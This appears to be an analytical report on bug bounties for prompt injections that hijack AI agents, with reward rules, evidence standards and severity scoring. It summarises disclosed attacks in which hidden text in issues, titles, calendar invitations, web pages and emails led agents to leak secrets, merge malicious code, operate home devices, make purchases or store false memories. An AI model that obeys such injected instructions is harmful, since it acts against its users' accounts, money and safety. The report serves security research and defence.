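OpenAI requires the action to be harmful, and a notice that loses the user their flat easily qualifies. If the hidden text instead made the assistant send the landlord a smiley face, the user would be puzzled and perhaps embarrassed, but the researcher would have proved the same control over the mailbox. The smiley face could count as a privileged action under Microsoft's wording, just as the notice does, but it might earn nothing under OpenAI's. Researchers therefore have a reason to demonstrate the most damaging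 message they can safely send between test accounts.

The ranking also depends on the type of harm. If the email made the assistant secretly send the user's tax documents to a stranger, and Google's panel treated the attack purely as a leak, the maximum reward in Gmail would fall to $15,000. The panel pays the highest reward that applies, so a researcher might still argue for the higher amount because forwarding an email is also an action. At OpenAI, the hijacking entry covers both leaks and harmful actions, so the maximum would stay the same.

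### Agent actions that earn nothing

Some attacks produce a real tool call but don't qualify for a bounty, most often because they affect only the attacker. Microsoft, for example, excludes prompt injections with no security impact on anyone else. If a researcher pastes hidden instructions into their own chat and the assistant then writes to the researcher's landlord, it has only sent a message the researcher could have sent themselves. To qualify, the researcher needs a second account to act as the victim and a way to get text from the attacker's account to the victim's.

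Microsoft's bounty rules exclude cases in which a model only pretends to run code it was given. Similarly, an assistant may tell a user that it has emailed the landlord to give notice on their flat when it never called the email tool. The false claim would upset the user, but it would be the only fault, because the landlord would have received nothing.

Agents that customers build themselves are a larger gap. In the Microsoft 365 event, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities in user-created agents with an insecure design or implementation. Suppose a letting agency builds an assistant on Microsoft's tools and lets it answer tenants' emails without approval, and a hostile email makes it cancel a tenant's lease. Microsoft could fairly blame the agency for leaving out the approval step. The agency could reply that Microsoft's product failed to keep a stranger's email from steering the assistant.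 The exclusion doesn't specify how much of the fault must lie in the agent's design before Microsoft stops paying, and there may be no bounty that covers the problem.

Programs differ in how they treat flaws in other companies' tools. In its event, Microsoft listed vulnerabilities "based on third parties" among the problems that typically earn nothing. Its standing program, however, covers outside and open-source components included in Copilot, and excludes third-party flaws only when they have no qualifying security impact on the service. OpenAI invites reports about connections through MCP but tells researchers to obey the terms of any third party involved. Even with OpenAI's invitation, a researcher who suspects that a shop's connector could make ChatGPT place unwanted orders may therefore need the shop's permission to test it.

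Microsoft's standing program also excludes vulnerabilities in OpenAI models, which researchers should report directly to OpenAI. When an assistant follows instructions hidden in an email, it isn't obvious whether the weakness belongs to the model or to the product around it. A researcher who can show the harm in Copilot should have a strong case, because Microsoft's classification covers injections that act on behalf of another user. If the researcher shows only that the underlying model is easy to manipulate, it's possible that neither company will pay, since OpenAI's safety program excludes jailbreaks and requires harm involving an actual product.

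Two more of Microsoft's exclusions could affect many reports about agents. One covers vulnerabilities that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". Asking for a summary of the morning's email is a very likely action, but an attack that needs the victim to open an odd file, copy its contents and tell the agent to obey them would probably be excluded. The other covers patterns for which Microsoft "is actively investigating broad mitigations". Every large developer of agents is looking for broad defences against prompt injection, so a strict reading could exclude nearly all prompt injection attacks. Microsoft can't intend that, since it rates such attacks as critical and offers bounties for them. But the exclusion does let the company refuse a new variation on a known attack, and Microsoft says that it makes these decisions at its sole discretion.

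### What Google has paid

Google publishes the most about its payments. By October 2025, when it opened the AI program, it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, which its abuse program had covered since 2023. heise's *Google*, an article on the company's 2025 bounties, puts that year's total for AI vulnerabilities at $890,000. This was about 5% of the record $17.1 million that Google paid through all its programs.

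Much of the AI bounty money may have come from one event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, the company's first devoted to AI, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That is a little under $6,000 per report, well below the current maximum for a rogue action. A similar event for Google's cloud services two months later produced 130 reports and $1.6 million, or about $12,300 per report. The average for a successful AI report may be higher, because some of the Tokyo reports may have earned nothing. Google says only that researchers filed them, although heise describes the 70 reports as valid.

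The new program, which opened in October, accounts for $390,000 of the 2025 total, according to heise. That leaves $500,000 for AI flaws outside it, more than the $430,000 Google reported in October for the whole period since 2023. Google may have counted the Tokyo awards separately or paid for some older reports late in the year.

None of these totals separates unauthorized actions from leaks, stolen models and other AI flaws. Google offers more for a rogue action than for any other AI flaw, but the published payments don't show how often it has paid the full $20,000.

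## What unauthorized actions have researchers demonstrated?

Researchers have made agents post messages, change code, delete calendar events, open the windows of a flat and transfer cryptocurrency on an attacker's orders. The bounties they have disclosed for these attacks range from $100 to $2,000, far below the maximums in the vendors' reward tables. There is less public evidence of agents sending ordinary emails or buying goods for an attacker.

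### Sending messages

In what is probably the closest real case to the landlord example, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser sent a resignation letter to its user's chief executive. OpenAI found the flaw behind this itself, so no outside researcher earned a bounty for it.

The clearest case with a bounty involves Gemini CLI Action, a Google tool that has an agent read and respond to issues, the threads where programmers discuss problems with a project on GitHub. Anyone can usually open an issue if the project is public. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, and a team that included researchers from Johns Hopkins University wrote an issue and comments that imitated a trusted part of the agent's prompt. The agent then posted a comment containing the project's Gemini API key, a secret code that lets software use Google's models on the project's account. Google paid $1,337, according to Guan, whose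 account of the attack is reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

The project's owners had allowed the agent to post replies, but they hadn't asked for the one that leaked the key. Google probably cared more about the leak than about the unwanted post, since a comment that only said "hello" would have done little harm.

In July 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentForger, an attack on ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees can build and connect to their work accounts. The attacker emailed an employee a link that led to the real ChatGPT site and contained instructions. If the employee was logged in and clicked the link, ChatGPT opened its tool for building agents and treated the instructions as the employee's first request. The tool then built and launched an agent with its approvals switched off, according to Zenity's *One Click, One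 Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

This agent could use any service the employee had already connected, such as Outlook, Gmail or Slack. The Decoder points out that ChatGPT therefore showed no new permission request that might have warned the victim. The agent took new orders from the attacker every five minutes, so the attacker could presumably have told it to write to the employee's colleagues or other contacts at any time. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions and found no sign of abuse.

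AgentForger works more like cross-site request forgery than like the landlord example. ChatGPT accepted the attacker's text as the user's request, so the text didn't have to divert the model from what the user wanted. This also made the flaw easier to fix, since OpenAI could change ordinary software instead of training a model to ignore hidden instructions.

IronCore Labs emailed an email agent to try to make it send back private information, but the direct attempts failed. Researchers have less reason to publish failures than successes, so there are probably many more failures than the public cases suggest.

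### Changing code and files

Guan's attack on Google's tool was one of three that used a method Guan named "Comment and Control". The name is a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked computers. The attacker doesn't need such a server, because the agent reads the attacker's instructions on GitHub and publishes the results there.

| Agent | Where the attacker's text was | What the agent did | Reward |
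|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a proposed code change | Ran commands and posted the project's secrets as a comment | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | An issue and its comments | Posted the project's API key as a comment | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | An invisible part of an issue | Added a file containing encoded secrets to a proposed code change | $500 |

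Anthropic's agent checks proposed code changes for security problems. Its harness copied each proposal's title straight into the prompt and let the agent run commands where the project's secrets were available. Guan wrote a title telling the agent to look for those secrets, and the agent published them as a "security finding".

Anthropic gave this flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10, but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that an attacker could get the same information with a different command, and recommended allowing only the few commands a reviewer needs.

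GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues, was harder to attack. GitHub had added three protections outside the model: a filter that hid secrets from the agent's commands, a scanner that looked for secrets in outgoing code, and a firewall. But the filter did not cover every running program, the scanner recognised secrets only in their usual form, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub itself. Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the person who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request.

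GitHub initially closed this report. Its staff called the problem a known issue that did not present a significant security risk, and said they could not reproduce it. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

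Anthropic paid the least despite rating its flaw's severity close to the maximum. diyhaven858's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a repost of a news report, says this may be because Anthropic's program handles flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety. None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public reference number for a vulnerability. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* warns that people using older versions might therefore not know about the risk.

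The attacks don't work on every project. By default, GitHub withholds secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code, so an attack through a proposal's title works only if the project has loosened this rule or the attacker already has some access. Microsoft also found a similar weakness in another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, that could expose a project's secrets when the tool processed untrusted content.

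The main harm from these three agents was the theft of secrets, though they also changed things on GitHub. Manifold Security, a company that studies AI agents, demonstrated a more direct change to a project's code. Its researchers submitted malicious code to a project where a Claude agent reviewed proposed changes, and falsely listed a famous AI researcher as the author. The agent first referred the proposal to a human, explaining that the author's reputation didn't justify approval. When the researchers submitted the same proposal again, the agent approved and merged it, The Hacker News reports. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a project shouldn't let an agent merge code without a person's approval.

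Programming agents on a developer's computer can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists several attacks that Rehberger published in August 2025. In one, GitHub Copilot edited a configuration file, which let an attacker run programs on the computer. This flaw received a CVE. In another, a sentence on a web page led an agent called OpenHands to download and run malware disguised as a support tool. Hidden comments in a downloaded file could lead to a similar result in Google's Antigravity programming tool, but Google has since fixed the flaw.

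### Operating devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant operate equipment in a flat. They put instructions in an invitation's title and sent the invitation to the victim, always one of the researchers. When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the real appointments. It then opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation. Other invitations made Gemini delete an appointment, or open a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim to the attacker.

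Gemini has separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Google had tried to prevent one agent from setting off another by letting only a central model start them. But the calendar agent passed the attacker's title to the central model as part of its answer. The title contained instructions to wait until the user wrote something like "thanks", and then to use the home agent. By then, the victim had already received the list of appointments and had no reason to expect anything else.

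The attack requires the victim to ask about their calendar or email, but many people do this several times a day. Nassi and colleagues therefore call it a "1/2-click" attack. The attacker also needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar must accept the invitation. The attack can open Zoom or a web browser only on Android. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of this and other attacks, adds that a question about the calendar does not always activate the hidden instructions.

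To rate these threats, the researchers adapted a standard from the car industry. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. By the study's criteria, most of the attacks need an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the victim (2). The average is

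(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

Nassi and colleagues rated their 14 scenarios by combining impact and likelihood. Four were critical: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads from one victim's contacts to the next. Another six were high or very high, which makes ten of 14, or 71%, although the paper gives the share as 73%. The researchers did not carry out every scenario themselves. The worm extends their email theft, and the disinformation scenario comes from earlier work by Rehberger.

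Some of the ratings are debatable. Opening the windows is rated critical because someone could then photograph the victim at home. The danger of burglary alone would have led to a rating of very high. Deleting an appointment is rated only medium because the victim can easily restore it, whereas Google's bounty program puts changes to a victim's account or data in its top category.

The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bounty program on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before the paper came out, Google introduced more confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of hidden instructions. It thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had recorded the attacks on its live products. The paper does not mention a reward.

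Google tested its fixes by rerunning the original attacks and variations on them. Nassi and colleagues instead estimated how well a set of defences they recommend would work. They assumed that an attacker would then need an AI expert, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17,

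which is just inside the "unlikely" range, and means that no threat rates higher than medium. But the result is sensitive to their assumptions. If preparation took less than a month, the score would be 1.33, the attacks would be "moderately likely", and streaming video of the victim would still be a high risk.

### Buying and paying

In 2025, the security company Guardio tested whether Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, would buy from a fake shop. For the test, reported in *Scamlexity*, Guardio created an imitation Walmart site, opened it in Comet and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch". Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in a saved address and credit card, and completed the order without asking for confirmation.

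This did not happen every time. In some runs, Comet detected something suspicious and refused, and in others it asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio does not give the number of runs, so the scam's success rate is unknown. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that in its own test purchases, Comet filled a cart but would not enter personal or payment details. The difference could be due to chance, the particular shop, or the version of Comet.

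It's also unclear whether the Apple Watch was an unauthorized purchase. The user asked for a watch, and the shop contained no hidden instructions. The user didn't knowingly agree to give a criminal their card number, but a person could have made the same mistake as the agent. A bounty program might reasonably treat this as ordinary fraud that the agent did too little to prevent.

Another of Guardio's tests fits the definition of an unauthorized action better. The testers built a page with a captcha, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, and, in invisible text, told the agent that it could solve this special "AI-friendly" captcha by clicking a button. Comet clicked it and downloaded a file, which was harmless in the test but could have been malware. Guardio later automated its attacks on Comet. In *AgenticBlabbering*, the testers intercepted the agent's reasoning, including its doubts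 about a page, and fed it into a program that rewrote the scam. They tricked Comet this way in less than four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

No vendor appears to have publicly paid a bounty for a report of an attacker tricking an agent into buying goods. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a hypothetical attack in which hidden text on a coupon site makes a shopping agent add a $100 gift card to an order.

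The closest case that earned a bounty involves Coinbase's AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents that can use a digital wallet. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker's text could make such an agent, without a person's approval, transfer tokens or give someone else almost unlimited permission to spend them. The researcher demonstrated this with recorded transactions on a test network. Coinbase confirmed the flaw, rated it medium severity, and paid $2,000. The researcher disagreed with the rating.

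### Planting false memories

Many agents keep notes between conversations. If an attacker's email made an agent save false bank details for the user's landlord, the agent might send the next month's rent to the attacker.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind, which they call MemGhost, on OpenClaw and other personal agents. These agents can check a user's email in the background and contact the user only when something seems important. The attacker sends a single email and cannot see how the agent reacts. An attempt counts as successful only if the agent saves the false information, does not tell the user, and acts on the information in a later conversation.

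Since the attacker has only one chance, the researchers first tested many emails on an agent they had set up themselves. They scored each email on whether the agent saved the false memory without mentioning it, then used the scores to train a language model to write such emails. On 56 test cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6. The attack also worked on other agents and got past several types of defence.

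These results depend on the user neither watching the agent's tool calls nor reading its saved notes. That is realistic for most people, especially when the agent works in the background. But the tests used a mailbox the researchers set up, so the success rates don't show how often a real attacker would get past a particular person's spam filter and settings.

Besides email, attackers can use web pages and software packages. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint has described how an agent can store hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Cisco found that a malicious software package could alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in every project on a computer. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw.

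### The Claude for Chrome reports

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read and act on web pages in the user's browser. Anthropic tested it before launch against 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded when the extension ran without safeguards. In one attack, an email told Claude to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene", according to aggregoctt's *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a repost of a news report.

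Anthropic has fixed at least one serious flaw that outsiders found in the Claude Chrome extension. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Koi reported that a malicious website could give Claude orders without the user clicking anything. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* explains that an attacker could have used this to get into a victim's Gmail account or read their Google Drive files. According to BeyondMachines, users with version 1.0.41 or later are protected from the flaw.

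In April 2026, another company, LayerX, showed that other browser extensions could also give Claude instructions, even if they had no special permissions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine preset tasks. Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start any of these tasks by imitating a user's click, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click came from a person. Anthropic had still not completely fixed this second problem by mid-July.

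The preset tasks include reading the user's email, latest document and calendar. TechRadar reports that the email task can also click the unsubscribe links in promotional messages, so an attacker could change which mail the victim receives. By default, the user has to approve the task before it runs, but it runs immediately if the user has chosen "Act without asking".

Manifold reported the fake clicks and a second weakness to Anthropic's bug bounty program on 21 May. The second weakness was a setting in the address of Claude's side panel that could turn off all permission checks before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them (The Hacker News, 2026).

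Anthropic closed the first report because it was already tracking the underlying problem through LayerX's earlier report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second as informative, meaning it didn't consider the issue a vulnerability that needed fixing. It argued that only the extension uses the setting, and only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

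Manifold replied that one extra line of code, rejecting clicks that no person had made, would fix the first problem. It checked version 1.0.80 on 7 July and found the relevant code unchanged, although a month earlier Anthropic had marked as resolved an internal report that was supposed to cover the fix. The Hacker News examined the same version and confirmed that the code had not changed, and there was still no fix on 14 July. Researchers quoted in Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* said that Anthropic had limited what other extensions could request but did not check who was making the request. On the second problem, Manifold accepted that an attacker could not yet reach the setting, but argued that a future bug might change that and allow an attack without any approval.

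Anthropic had a conventional reason not to pay for the report on fake clicks, since LayerX had already reported the underlying problem. That doesn't explain why the extension still accepted fake clicks seven weeks later. Anthropic's decision on the second report is easier to defend, because Manifold had found a missing safeguard rather than a complete attack. Removing the setting would still have been a sensible precaution.

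### What accepted reports have in common

In each of the four cases with a published reward, an attacker's text led to a result that the vendor could check. The three GitHub agents exposed a project's secrets in a comment or file, and the Coinbase agent made transfers that anyone could look up.

Anthropic closed the reports about the fake clicks and the panel setting. The fake clicks could affect a victim's account, but Anthropic already knew about them, and the attacker first had to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. An attacker could not use the panel setting to gain access. Anthropic did fix Koi's attack, which required only that the victim visit a website.

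However, a vendor may pay a reward without accepting that its product was faulty. GitHub gave Guan $500 but described the flaw as a known limitation, and Anthropic paid $100 for an attack on a tool that it said was not designed to resist prompt injection. A high severity rating also doesn't guarantee a large reward, since Coinbase paid 20 times as much for a medium flaw as Anthropic did for a critical one.

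We can't tell from these cases how often vendors reject reports about agents, because there are only a few and researchers chose which ones to publicise. But Guan's exchange with GitHub suggests how a researcher might change a vendor's mind. GitHub had built a filter to hide secrets from Copilot's commands, so it had already decided that Copilot should not expose them, and Guan only had to show that the filter didn't work.

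## How is a report proved and its severity rated?

A researcher who reports an unauthorized action has to show that it really happened and that an attacker could cause it to happen to someone else. An agent's behavior can vary between attempts, so one success could be a fluke. OpenAI therefore requires a hijack to work at least 50% of the time. Companies have found no comparable measure of severity. Microsoft relies heavily on whether the victim has to click anything, which is a better guide to how easily an attack succeeds than to how much damage it does.

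### Evidence of a real action

To report the case of the notice to the landlord, a researcher should own both the stranger's account and the victim's. Microsoft tells researchers to use test accounts and avoid harming customers' data. It also tells them to include "MSOBB" in the account name where possible so that its staff can recognise the activity as research.

The victim's account should have ordinary settings, because an attack proves much less if the researcher has first told the assistant to obey every email. The report also needs the victim's exact request, since a broad request might have allowed the assistant to send some replies.

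For its Microsoft 365 Copilot event, Microsoft asked researchers to describe how they expected the system to behave. Reports about ordinary software often include this too. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* includes a report about Windows 10 in which a restricted program could create a link to a location where it had no permission to write. The expected result was that Windows would refuse. Windows has a fixed rule for this, but the expected result for an assistant depends on the user's request.

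A screenshot of the assistant's message "I've sent the notice" proves very little, since models sometimes produce such messages without having acted. A tool call in a log is better evidence, but a safeguard might have blocked the call or the mail server might have rejected the message. The most convincing evidence comes from outside the conversation, such as the notice arriving in an inbox the researcher set up as the landlord's. For a deleted folder, the researcher can show that it existed before the attack and was gone after reloading the page. This kind of evidence also reveals actions that the agent's replies leave out.

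The conversation record then connects the result to its cause. In Copilot, a researcher types "/id" to get a conversation ID and includes it in the report. During the Microsoft 365 event, researchers also had to click "thumbs down" and enter "MSRC report" with the ID. Staff can presumably use the ID to find the original exchange, which helps if they can't reproduce the attack. But the record of one successful run doesn't show how often the attack works.

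Until October 2026, Microsoft graded reports as low, medium or high quality. The two higher grades required an attack that worked reliably "within a reasonable period of time" and contained no redundant instructions. Redundancy is harder to judge in an injection than in a program. Removing a sentence that looks redundant could make the attack fail more often. A high-quality report also had to explain how each part of the attack affected the target, but researchers often can't tell why a model followed one paragraph and ignored another.

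Microsoft (2026) replaced these grades with two, "Complete" and "Not Complete", for reports submitted on or after 20 October. An incomplete Copilot report now earns a tenth of the full reward, so the smaller reductions described earlier apply only to low-quality reports submitted before that date.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI applies its 50% requirement to attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a victim's agent, but sets no percentage for other harmful agent actions. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is for high-severity problems that are "consistently reproducible", so passing the 50% test may not be enough to earn it. A report must also recommend clear steps to reduce the problem to qualify for that reward.

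OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times a researcher should run the attack, and this makes a considerable difference. Suppose the test is ten runs, with at least five successes needed to pass. If an attack works with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is

P(k) = [10! / (k!(10 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k).

For an attack that works 30% of the time, adding the results for k = 5 to k = 10 gives about a 15% chance of passing. The table compares this with other success rates and with a longer test of 20 runs.

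| How often the attack really works | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 10 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% |

An attack that meets OpenAI's requirement exactly would still fail the ten-run test 38% of the time. A researcher whose attack works 30% of the time could run five sets of ten and submit only the best, which would pass 56% of the time. A trustworthy report therefore includes every run. It should also include some runs in which the stranger's email contains no instructions, to check whether the assistant would have written to the landlord anyway.

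The threshold makes triage much easier. If an attack works half the time, staff who try it four times have a 94% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 34% for an attack that works 10% of the time. The threshold also helps engineers check a fix. An unfixed 50% attack would fail ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time, but an unfixed 10% attack would do so 35% of the time. Engineers would need to see the 10% attack fail about 66 times in a row to be equally sure of the fix.

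However, an attacker can send the same email to many people and may need only one success. If an attack works 10% of the time and reaches 50 independent users, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995,

or about 99.5%. On average it would succeed against five of them. Yet this attack would almost never pass the ten-run test.

The results for different users might not be fully independent. If the vendor notices the first attempt and blocks the email for everyone, the other attempts fail too. But an attacker can also try the same person more than once. If three different emails each work 30% of the time and their results are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one works. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would count the three emails as one attack that passes the threshold.

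The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a successful attack does. An attack that empties a bank account 10% of the time is worse than one that sends an embarrassing message 60% of the time, but only the second qualifies under the hijacking entry. OpenAI could still reward the first under its case-by-case exception for flaws outside its categories.

There is still a reasonable argument for requiring a 50% success rate. No current model resists every injection, so attacks that work occasionally are probably easy to find, and OpenAI could receive more of them than it can investigate. A determined attacker would also try to improve a weak attack, as Zhang and colleagues did when they trained a model to write emails that planted false memories. But a researcher who gets stuck at 30% may never report the weakness. A lower threshold for severe and irreversible actions would reduce this problem,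 though staff would have to run more tests.

### Microsoft's severity ladder

Microsoft rates the most serious prompt injections as Critical if they need no user interaction and Important if they need "one or more clicks". It treats these ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

It makes sense to count the clicks an attack needs when rating its severity. An attack that needs a click fails against everyone who doesn't click, while a zero-click attack can reach a whole company before anyone notices. Staff can also check whether a click is needed without estimating the value of what is at risk, such as someone's flat.

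But it isn't always clear what counts as interaction. The mailbox assistant reads the stranger's email only after its user asks for a summary. If that request counted, hardly any attack on an assistant that waits for instructions could be Critical, so Microsoft probably doesn't count ordinary use of the product. Much of the security industry rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming*, the latest version of CVSS separates passive interaction, such as a routine login, from active interaction, such as deliberately turning off a security feature. Asking for a summary looks passive, and approving an outgoing message looks active.

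The number of clicks an attack needs is also a poor measure of its consequences. On Microsoft's ladder, a zero-click attack that sends the landlord a smiley face could be Critical, while a one-click attack that transfers the user's savings would be Important. AgentForger needed one click to give an attacker access to an employee's connected accounts. A similar flaw in a Microsoft product would rank below the zero-click attack on the ladder, although staff could depart from the guidelines.

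### Comparing four actions

Four other properties help show how serious an action is: whether the user can reverse it, what they could lose, how much access the agent has, and whether the user would notice. The table applies these properties to four actions an attacker might make an assistant take.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | What could the user lose? | What access does the agent need? | Would the user notice? |
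|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Yes, by deleting the draft | Usually nothing, unless they send it | Permission to write drafts | Probably, when they next open their drafts |
| Send an email | Rarely, though they can send a correction | Anything from a little dignity to a flat | Permission to send mail as the user | Perhaps only when someone replies |
| Delete a folder | Often, if there is a recycle bin or backup | Anything from old receipts to years of work | Permission to delete files | When they next need the folder |
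| Make a payment | Sometimes, through the bank or seller | The amount paid | A saved card, bank account or digital wallet | Quickly if the bank sends alerts |

The draft is usually the least serious of the four. However, an attacker could alter a draft that the user already intends to send, for instance by changing the bank details on an invoice, and the user would send it without noticing. A reversible change can therefore become irreversible when it is hard to see.

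The severity of a sent email depends almost entirely on its contents and recipient. The severity of a deleted folder depends more on the agent's access, since an agent that can also empty the recycle bin and delete the backups could make the loss permanent. A payment is easier to rate because it has an amount, but the payment method also matters, since a user has a much better chance of recovering a card payment than a cryptocurrency transfer.

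If none of these attacks needed a click, the last three would probably all be Critical on Microsoft's severity scale. The draft might be Critical too, because a stranger has no right to write in someone else's mailbox. These ratings wouldn't help an engineer decide which flaw to fix first.

The agent's access also makes it hard to know what a demonstration proves. If a mail server fails to check permissions, an attacker who can send a smiley face can send any other message too. A model might send the smiley face but refuse to send a resignation letter, even though both require the same access. Staff can't assume that the agent's worst available action would succeed as often as the harmless one in the report, so the researcher has to test the harmful message too.

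### Scoring agent actions with CVSS

CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) dates to November 2023, the score depends on how difficult an attack is and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker could read data, change it, or stop people from using it. The score covers effects on both the vulnerable system and other systems connected to it.

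CVSS suits some unauthorized actions well. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS can score flaws in an AI system's data, capabilities and actions because they usually resemble traditional vulnerabilities. It gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can use a tool to look up orders. If an injection makes the chatbot use that tool for an attacker, the result resembles any other failure to protect customer records.

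Ordinary vulnerability databases already include such flaws. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 19 in the category for software that fails to keep outside text separate from a developer's instructions to a model. One of them, published in October 2026, could have let a logged-in GitLab user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run unintended commands.

The notice to the landlord is harder to score. It adds one message to a mailbox, which is a small change to the system's data, and the loss of the flat happens outside any computer. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which owns CVSS, states that the base score measures severity, not risk. CVSS has optional measures called Recovery and Value Density, whose names suggest reversibility and value at stake, but these supplemental measures don't change the score, according to the specification (FIRST, 2023).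 Recovery also concerns how a system returns to service after an attack, rather than whether someone can get their money back.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) provides some evidence that CVSS can rate agent flaws too low. It compares the CVSS scores of "skills", which are add-ons for agents, with a language model's assessments. Skills containing prompt injections had an average CVSS score of 3.57, in the low range, and those that exposed data averaged only 1.84. The model still flagged the data-exposing skills as suspicious because their instructions created ways to send data out that CVSS didn't capture. The model's assessments may be wrong, but CVSS gave low scores to some add-ons that a reviewer would want to investigate.

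The severity rating can also depend on the scoring system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with an older method from OWASP, the web security foundation. Six were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. Only OWASP's method considers the attacker's motive, and only CVSS considers whether the attack requires a user to act.

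### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has since developed a scoring system specifically for agents, called AIVSS. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The score starts with CVSS 4.0 and adds points for features of the agent that could make an attack worse:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T] × M.

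C is the CVSS score. F is the total for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, including its tools, memory and ability to act without approval. T is 1 if criminals are using the attack, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker's instructions make an agent use its programming tools to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the agent's features total 9 out of 10. OWASP assumes a demonstrated attack and weak safeguards, so the score is

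[9.4 + (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97] × 1 ≈ 9.9.

This attack was already critical under CVSS, so the extra calculation changes little. It raises the score much more in another example, where an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. Although that assistant has no relevant tools, its score rises from 2.1 (low) to 7.1 (high). OWASP says this is because the main risk comes from how the company has set up the agent, so restricting the agent would help more than fixing the original flaw.

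The starting score of 2.1 is also questionable. In this example, OWASP counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as active user interaction, which lowers the score. But Tenable describes active interaction as something the targeted user does. Correcting this would probably raise both scores.

The more serious problem for a bounty program is that the formula brings the scores of different flaws closer together, which makes it harder for triage staff to decide what to fix first. With the second example's feature total of 6.5, two flaws in the same agent that are five points apart under CVSS end up less than two points apart under AIVSS. OWASP's ten examples range from low to critical under CVSS, with three rated critical. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so real reports might vary more.

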